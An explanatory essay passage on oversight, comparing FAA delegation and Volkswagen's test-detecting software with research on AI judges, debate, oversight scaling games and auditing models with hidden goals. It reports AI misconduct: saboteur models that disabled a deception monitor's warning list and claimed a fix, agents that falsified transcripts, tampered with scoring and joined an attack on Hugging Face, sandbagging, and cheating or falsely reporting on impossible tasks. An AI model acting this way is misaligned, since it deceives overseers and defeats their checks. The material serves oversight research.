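The FAA cannot employ a specialist in every system of every new aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate for this reason, and concludes that even extensive delegation is not inherently unsafe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death. This record is only weak evidence that delegation is safe, because good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to it, and many of the aircraft were older designs.

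The MCAS case includes some evidence in favour of delegation. In December 2015, 15 months before the FAA approved the aircraft, an authorized representative inside Boeing asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the weakness behind both crashes. FAA engineers had not noticed it. Six months later, an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if MCAS received faulty sensor data. A colleague replied, wrongly, that it would shut down immediately.

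Neither concern reached the FAA. No rule required the representatives to pass such concerns on, and under Boeing's procedures they were supposed to try to settle problems internally first. In a November 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The representatives understood the aircraft but had little independence from Boeing, and the more independent FAA understood too little about it.

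Checking the representatives' work afterwards was unlikely to make up for this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2015 inspector general finding that the problems FAA staff identified in delegated work were often minor, such as paperwork errors. A weak overseer may report many small faults because it can recognise those. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and other staff warned that later spot checks would probably miss unsafe designs.

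Ending delegation would leave a few dozen FAA engineers with work that occupied 1,500 people at Boeing. Letting the representatives speak freely to the FAA would probably be more useful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that they be able to contact the FAA's experts directly without fear of reprisal, and that the FAA be more directly involved in safety-critical work.

### Where delegation stands in 2026

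In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 further recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted them all. Two are still listed as open. One of these is to update the rule for certifying changes to existing models, under which Boeing had certified the 737 MAX.

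The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, and renewed the company's authority for three years from June 2025. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, not that its design is safe. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

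### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

Volkswagen's regulators had a test that should have made them less dependent on the company's explanations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) limit cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. In the standard test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and an instrument analyses the exhaust. Manufacturers run most of these tests, and the EPA repeats some.

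The pattern of speeds in the emissions test is public, and few drivers would reproduce it on a road. Volkswagen's software compared it with the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It also checked air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. When these readings matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

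Volkswagen's engineers had started developing this software around 2006, after concluding that they could not build a diesel that would both meet the new American limit and sell well. More accurate laboratory measurements would not have caught them, because the cars really did meet the limit during the test.

The trick was not new. In 1998, seven truck engine makers settled with the American government over engines that met the limits in the standard test but polluted much more on the motorway. As part of the settlement, engineers at West Virginia University developed portable equipment to measure a truck's emissions on the road. But regulators kept using laboratory tests for cars.

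### Three diesels on the road

Road tests in Europe had shown that diesel cars there polluted far more than their laboratory results suggested. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected American diesels to do better because the limits were stricter. It hoped to use them as an example for Europe, not to catch Volkswagen. It hired West Virginia University to test American diesels, and a team of five, including two graduate students, did the study for about $50,000.

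In 2013, the team tested two Volkswagens and a BMW in California. They put a portable analyser in the back of each car, connected it to the exhaust, and drove around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one of the Volkswagens to Seattle and back. The legal limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
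| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit on most routes |

Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in CARB's laboratory. The BMW, also a diesel, stayed close to the limit in ordinary driving, so the portable equipment and the Californian roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results. The team did not know why the Volkswagens were so much dirtier on the road, and did not accuse the company of cheating.

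### From odd measurements to an admission

The team presented its results at a conference in March 2014 and published them in May. CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December, it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem.

CARB tested updated cars in May 2015 and found that they still emitted too much on the road. Its engineers then ran one part of the standard laboratory test over and over, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen offered further technical explanations, but none accounted for the results. In its 2017 plea agreement, the company admitted using software updates to make some cars better at detecting the laboratory test, while telling regulators and customers that the updates were improvements.

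The regulators also put pressure on Volkswagen by refusing to approve its 2016 diesels for sale in the United States until the company explained the emissions. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored instructions from superiors and told CARB that the cars behaved differently in the laboratory. The company formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA made it public on 18 September.

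By then, Volkswagen had been selling the cars in the United States for about seven years, starting with its 2009 models. The software was in about 480,000 cars there and 11 million worldwide. The university team had found the discrepancy by testing three cars, but establishing the cause took 16 months from the team's report. It also required the regulators' power to block sales and an employee willing to disobey orders.

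### Why the smaller team succeeded

The team at West Virginia University knew far less than Volkswagen about the engines and had never seen the software. It did not need that knowledge to check the cars' emissions, because anyone can compare a measurement in grams per mile with a legal limit. The team members were, however, specialists in measuring exhaust.

The result also did not depend on anything Volkswagen said, because the team chose the routes and operated the analyser itself. The trading records held outside Madoff's firm would have provided the same kind of independent check.

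Independence would not have been enough without the change of setting. CARB's laboratory was independent of Volkswagen too, and the cars passed there because the software recognised the test. A drive through Los Angeles did not match the pattern it was looking for, so the car behaved as it would for any owner. (AI models that recognise tests raise the same problem.)

The method worked quickly partly because the Volkswagens polluted too much on almost every trip. MCAS was dangerous mainly when a sensor failed, and the 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash. If a fault appears on one flight in 100,000, someone who observed 1,000 ordinary flights would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it, and observing more flights until it appeared would mean waiting for an accident.

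But an overseer can cause a rare failure on purpose. The FAA could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, fed MCAS a false sensor reading without warning them, and timed their responses. It would have needed to know which failure to test, but not how the software worked in detail. The authorized representative who asked about a single faulty sensor in 2015 could have identified that failure.

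The FAA would also have needed to check the simulator. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review who used Boeing's engineering simulator found that it did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel that pilots use to move the stabiliser by hand. That force increases with speed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position, so pilots could find the task much easier in the simulator than in a real emergency.

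A week after making Volkswagen's cheating public, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests in conditions cars might meet in normal driving. Officials refused to reveal what the new tests would be.

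## Tests in which the weaker overseer is an AI model

Researchers can give the same work to several AI overseers and count each one's mistakes, whereas nobody can rerun the approval of the 737 MAX with a better inspector. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had weaker models judge whether stronger models' answers were right. The test used 976 programming competition problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judges saw both the problem and the proposed answer, so there was a knowledge gap between them and the stronger models but no information gap.

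The researchers compared two procedures. In open consultancy, the stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model also acted as a critic, deciding whether it agreed with the answer and explaining why. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so this was the tougher comparison for debate that Roger had recommended.

They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to wrong and right answers even if one kind is rare. For wrong answers, F1 is twice the number the judge correctly rejects, divided by the sum of the number it rejects and the number that are wrong. F1 for right answers is calculated the same way from the answers the judge accepts, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The made-up overseer who flagged 12 of 100 pieces of work and found 6 of the 10 flawed ones has an F1 of 12/22 (55%) for flawed work and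 168/178 (94%) for sound work, so the macro-F1 is 74%. Somebody who approved everything unread would have the same accuracy, 90%, but a macro-F1 of 47%.

| Task | Stronger model (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
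| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The critic clearly helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Gemini 3 Flash was far weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro and solved only one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it much better at judging Pro's solutions. This is presumably because checking a proposed rule against the examples is easier than discovering the rule.

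In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic's first message produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. The size of the gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions made Qwen3.5-35B a better judge on its own, so the critic added only 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

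### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only under two conditions, one of which is that it must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Every critic solved more problems than its judge, but in the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at checking an answer.

The other condition is that the judge must test what the critic says. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program with that input or just decide whom to believe. The researchers counted how many of the judges' explanations for correct verdicts showed the judge's own working. In the successful pairings, at least 78% did under every procedure. The other two judges checked less when they had a critic. gpt-oss-20B did its own working in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of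 debates, and Qwen3-4B did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. SEC staff made a similar mistake when they assumed that earlier examiners had already looked into Madoff.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have done about as well by relying on the critic alone. A judge that checks the critic's claims is more useful if the critic might lie, but these critics had no reason to. A weak judge might do much worse if the critic were lying to protect another copy of itself.

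Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. An unrelated measure would still have a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the three successes above the two failures, and the researchers considered several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. Neither condition held in the two failed pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether meeting just one would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which might explain their success instead. A developer could at least test both conditions in advance, using problems with known answers.

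### Two confident models that are both wrong

Three months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako published much worse results. In one experiment, two copies of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, each wrote a solution to a programming task. The even smaller GPT-5-nano judged the solutions and could accept both, one or neither. It accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions. The rate rose to 39% when each copy argued for its own solution separately, and to 90% when the two copies debated.

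Debate lowered the judge's accuracy most when both solutions were wrong. In these cases, the judge's verdicts were 62% accurate after separate arguments but 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think that when a judge sees two models answering each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right. Judges in the hidden-text experiments could safely assume this because one of the two answers was always right, but an auditor has no guarantee that either answer is.

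Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the 16 comparisons in the February experiments and better in only one. Some of these comparisons used a single solution and a critic, much like the successful experiments in May, so the change of format does not fully explain the improvement. The choice of judges may have mattered more. The only judges in February were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B was also one of the two judges that gained nothing from a critic in May. A weak auditor may need a certain level of skill to benefit from a critic.

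The researchers also had trouble with their answer key, because 171 of the 1,140 original programming tasks had faulty tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing the tasks raised the judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Models debating a task often pointed out its ambiguities, so a debate could help the researchers even when it misled the judge.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argue before weaker AI judges. When a single consultant chose which answer to defend, judges were as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right, so their approval was no evidence that the answer was correct. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. But on questions that didn't involve an article hidden from the judge, judges did little or no better with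 a debate than by answering alone. Tests of AI judges by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues also had mixed results.

A weak judge is more reliable if it has a test that works whatever the stronger model argues. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a model claiming to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). A judge can multiply both the claimed answer and the original matrices by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. A wrong answer passes each check at most half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Most questions have no test like this. When the same researchers had one AI model challenge another's answers to difficult exam questions, the answers that the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for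 some pairs of models but not for others.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Most of these experiments tested a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how an overseer's chances change as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker and used Elo ratings, which come from chess, to measure each player's skill. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the attacker's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

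1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

If an overseer rated 1,000 faces an attacker rated 1,200, the overseer wins about 24% of the time. The gap divided by 400 is 0.5, 10 to the power of 0.5 is about 3.16, and 1/(1 + 3.16) is about 0.24. The overseer's chance is 50% with equal ratings and 9% with a 400-point disadvantage.

Each model got two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as attacker. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They then drew lines showing how much the ratings in each game rose with each extra point of general rating. The lines should eventually go flat at both ends, where extra ability stops affecting the results. For example, a slightly cleverer toddler still loses at chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

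The last column of the table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against a model 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains from being more capable | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | Judges, but not debaters | 51.7% |
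| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the attacker has hidden in a program | Attackers, overseers hardly at all | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseers, attackers hardly at all | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

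The percentages are estimates from the fitted lines, not results of actual games. They also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, because a model that escapes detection would become the next overseer.

A chain of overseers helps only if an overseer would usually beat an attacker as capable as itself. Suppose the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, and each of those points adds one point of skill at the game for both sides. If the game favours neither side, checking the target directly works 9% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them lowers this to 6%, because both checks must work and each works only 24% of the time. If the game instead gives overseers a 400-point advantage, a direct check works 50% of the time. Adding one model in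 between raises this to 58%, because each check now works 76% of the time. Adding a second intermediate model lowers it slightly, to 56%.

In Backdoor Code, the game results were less alarming than the 10% estimate. Even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the estimate seems to describe an attacker stronger than any in the experiment. The overseer also wins if the attacker's backdoor doesn't work, so the win rate is not a detection rate. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better at fooling the overseer.

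The other games are further from real oversight. In Wargames, both models describe what they would do, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turns their plans into a story and decides whether the AI escaped. In 12% of the stories, the AI tried to manipulate a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, a name Gemini kept reusing. Models that succeed in these stories may not be able to carry out or stop a real escape.

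### Looking for a goal that researchers have hidden

The judges in these tests knew which answer or program to examine, but somebody auditing a whole model has to decide what to look for. Researchers study this with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model to have a secret goal or habit and investigators try to find out what it is. These games are planted-flaw tests in which the flaw is in the model's character instead of its work.

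Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with four teams of people. The researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to hide this goal. Three of the four teams discovered the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

An AI investigator can repeat an audit as often as researchers like because it starts afresh each time, whereas people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigated the same model and found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use *interpretability* tools, which give some insight into a model's internal workings. The interpretability tools and the training data were crucial to its successes. In one investigation, the agent used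 the interpretability tools to form a suspicion that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed it. An outside auditor who could only chat with a model would have no evidence from its training data or internal workings.

Single agents tended to fixate on their first theory. When Anthropic's researchers ran many agents at once and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four fully independent agents, each with a 13% chance of success, would have at least one success about as often (43% of the time), so the extra agents probably pursued many of the same theories. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the results may look better than they would on an unfamiliar model.

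### Fifty-six models with secrets

One game is weak evidence of how an auditor would do in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models for auditors to investigate. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits. One habit was flattering every user, another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They created each habit in four ways, all of which included training the model not to confess.

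The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined each target 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses at the end of every investigation. One correct guess out of ten counted as a success.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Talk to the target | 35.5% |
| Also write the start of a text for the target to continue | About 35% |
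| The same, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Also see the target's answers when researchers altered its internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Asking the target to continue a text can reveal things that it hides in conversation, but the investigator never used this tool in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available. The helper wrote up to 100 openings at a time and returned all the target's continuations. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, like the investigator, so the rise in success from about 35% to 58% came from a better procedure rather than a more capable model. A better procedure might also have been enough for the SEC's examiners.

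A similar tool exposed the model that favoured Anthropic. It made the target write messages a user might send, and the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated researchers from different companies. The investigator found the bias in 29 of 32 investigations of two versions of the model, but rarely through conversation alone.

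Other tools did harm. The one meant to encourage honesty often made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. The investigator also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One target became wildly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy even though summaries of the target's conversations described the enthusiasm directly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a theory was easy compared with thinking of the right one.

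The target's training mattered as much as the investigator's tools. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of target and 22.2% with the hardest. Nobody knows which type a future model with a real hidden goal would resemble. The researchers also deliberately trained a narrow habit into each target, and such a habit may leave clearer traces than a goal that developed gradually.

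Every target had a planted habit, so the study provides no false-alarm rate. An investigator who made ten guesses about a model with no planted habit might make ten false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter standard for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. Investigators had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was, and they had to support each accusation with understandable evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators could not identify the sandbagging models without access to the models' internal workings.

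### Evidence that the summary left out

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and used two others as innocent comparisons. An AI agent tested all five models in about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results.

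The researcher classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident in identifying each of the three saboteurs. The AI agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of them. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly. But the innocent models also misbehaved fairly often, and when the agent combined its findings, the serious cases were lost among thousands of less serious ones. The researcher found the serious cases by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

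In one of these conversations, a user asked a saboteur to repair a program that monitored AI models for deception but kept crashing because it ran out of memory. The saboteur stopped the crashes by making the functions that supplied the program's list of warning signs return nothing, then reported that it had fixed the program. An average score for thousands of conversations can easily hide a case like this, but a person who reads the conversation will see the problem at once. A developer could therefore have an AI auditor pass its most serious findings to a person instead of summarising them.

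This test was easy in one important respect, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to avoid detection. Some of them wrote openly about their hidden goal in their reasoning. A model that sabotaged its work through plausible mistakes, or that behaved well whenever it suspected a test, would be much harder to catch. The test was harder than a real audit in another respect, because the innocent models misbehaved more than the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. The agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if it had compared them with that version.

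### Weaker and stronger auditors

None of these auditing games compares weaker AI auditors with stronger ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used only Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. It is newer and probably more capable than the Llama model it investigated, so their success rates don't measure how well a weak auditor can examine a stronger model. Engels and colleagues come closest to that comparison, because they tested many models as the overseer in each of their games. More capable overseers were clearly better at judging debates but hardly better at finding backdoors in code.

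These tests also don't include an auditor that is restricted in dangerous capabilities but strong at alignment research. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B are weak at almost everything, so their failures are poor evidence about a capable model that lacks only a skill such as hacking. That model might find most of the habits in *AuditBench* as easily as an unrestricted one, since recognising flattery or political bias takes no knowledge of hacking. It might do much worse at auditing a model that hid an attack in code.

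Researchers could use the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues have released to measure how knowledge of hacking affects an auditor's performance. They could copy a capable auditor, remove the copy's knowledge of hacking, and have both auditors investigate the same models. They would need to add some models that secretly write insecure code, and some with no hidden behavior to count false alarms.

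## Differences between human overseers and AI auditors

Nobody could run that comparison on people, because it would mean copying an SEC examiner, removing the copy's knowledge of options and sending both to inspect Madoff. Several other differences between AI auditors and human overseers also favour the AI. Because of others, AI auditors may do worse than human overseers, whose record is often already poor.

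### Reading every record

Human inspectors work from samples, but an AI auditor can read a whole archive. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, because somebody had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search for other cases. A first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and found three break-ins. It missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth break-in.

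The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take more than 400 people a year. But Claude reviewed only 2% of the archive, and an incident that left none of the expected signs would have been in the 98% it didn't review. Finding the four known incidents again was a kind of planted-flaw test, but a small and easy one. In the earlier miss, nobody had given the auditor the right transcripts, so its reading ability had little to do with the failure.

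Reading everything also helps only if the records are genuine. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Like the trading records that Madoff handed to the SEC, a transcript that the overseen model can edit is not an independent check.

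### Repeating an audit and replaying the model

Running a model many times can be very cheap. In the experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), 1,260 AI agents each attempted a short programming task for a total of $51 in model fees, or about four cents per attempt. Studying long records costs much more. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study the Hugging Face attack. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, and says it had to leave much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents".

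Investigators can also restart a model from an earlier point and change one thing. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Claude Mythos 5 just before it submitted malicious code and varied what it knew about its target. Kotz, by contrast, could only guess what would have happened if SEC staff had written to the Depository Trust Company in 1992. One weakness of replays is that the model may notice that its surroundings are simulated.

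A developer can also examine a model's internal activity, whereas the SEC could not look inside Madoff's head. This was crucial to some of the successes in auditing games, but a method that exposes planted faults may miss faults that arise on their own. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a detector that read a model's internal activity to tell when it was writing faulty programs. It scored 99.3% on a model they had trained to write such programs, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar detector did little better than guessing on a model that had become misleading as a side effect of ordinary training.

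### No career to protect

An AI auditor has no client to lose and no supervisor waiting for it to start the next examination. This could be an advantage, because human auditors who expose a fraud often lose the client.

But the people who receive the auditor's report still have careers to protect, and a developer that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it. Outside investigators feel some of the same pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credits, and it stands by its conclusions. But it admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. If an AI auditor reports something alarming, people under similar pressure will decide what to do about it.

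### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. The agents gather evidence on whether the next model is scheming, and if the risk looks low enough, that model joins the research on its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not sabotaging anything, but argue that the plan could still fail because some of the work has no clear standard of success and humans make systematic errors in judging it. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in real use.

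Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to catch an AI's mistakes:

1. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones people don't notice.
2. The mistakes may be unfamiliar. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check.
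3. The results may be correlated. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are much weaker evidence if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, and agents that share training are more likely to share assumptions.
4. There will be much more research, with more errors in total and less time to review each piece.
5. Some arguments may be beyond any human reader.

Experiments eventually forced nineteenth-century physicists to give up their belief that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

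The paper contains more argument than measurement, but it cites figures from developers' own tests. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to find.

This argument is about human reviewers, and some of it changes if the reviewer is an AI. Volume should be less of a problem for an AI, which can read millions of transcripts. A model may also recognise another model's odd mistakes more easily than a person would, unless it is prone to the same ones. But a weak AI auditor probably couldn't follow an argument too advanced for human experts either. Researchers have measured the other two problems, training for approval and correlated errors.

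### Training for approval

Chatbots usually learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Wen and colleagues tested how this training affects people's ability to spot wrong answers.

One small model was trained on reading questions from QuALITY and another on programming problems. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the text in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

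| What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: answers that chatbot users would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading: arguments that judges of similar questions would believe | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks after training. People approved 14 percentage points more of the programs, for example, although barely more of them were correct. People had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540).

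Training removed the flaws that people look for. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its false arguments were consistent and its invented statistics were more believable. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, contradictions had been one of the main ways people caught GPT-3.5's errors. The programming model began to write tangled, hard-to-read code that passed all the students' simple tests. One of its programs passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem.

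When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less. The trouble therefore came from rewarding approval rather than from training itself. The models were much smaller than today's and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may be different now. The programming result is also less direct, because the researchers used two simple tests in training as a substitute for human approval. They had noticed that people mostly try only a couple of simple tests.

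The agents in the Hugging Face attack were far more capable models that faced a similar pressure. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they soon worked out how to produce the secret code that would count as proof of success. They wrongly believed that another model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the code improperly. According to METR, they therefore looked for ways to rewrite the transcripts, replace the program they were supposed to break into, or tamper with the scoring.

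A strong model trained to satisfy a weak auditor will probably learn what the auditor misses. Keeping the auditor's verdicts out of training would help, but might not be enough. A developer that retrains the model each time the auditor objects, and releases the first version that passes, is still selecting for flaws the auditor misses.

### Shared blind spots

A second auditor adds little if it misses the same things as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. With 349 models and a second set of questions, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

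Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Using another developer's model as the auditor would therefore remove only a small part of the overlap, and the overlap may grow as models improve.

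These figures don't show that models share more errors than people do, because a good multiple-choice question has one especially tempting wrong answer, which people also tend to choose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) attempts a comparison with people, using 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean that they always rose and fell together). Earlier research had typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

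If *n* forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical squared error to

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

of what one forecaster would manage alone. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would cut it to 47%. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 would cut it only to 85%, so the second and third models contribute very little. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other studies, and an event that surprises everybody pushes all the errors the same way.

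Kim and colleagues also tested models as graders, using the answers of each developer's most accurate model as the answer key. These graders overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same developer, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

Suppose a strong model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker auditor, which would get 70 right, accepts only the answers that match its own. The auditor also gets 12 of the strong model's 15 missed questions wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 12, the auditor accepts about 7 of the 15 errors. It also rejects 18 correct answers because its own answers to those questions are wrong. It therefore scores the strong model at about 74 instead of 85.

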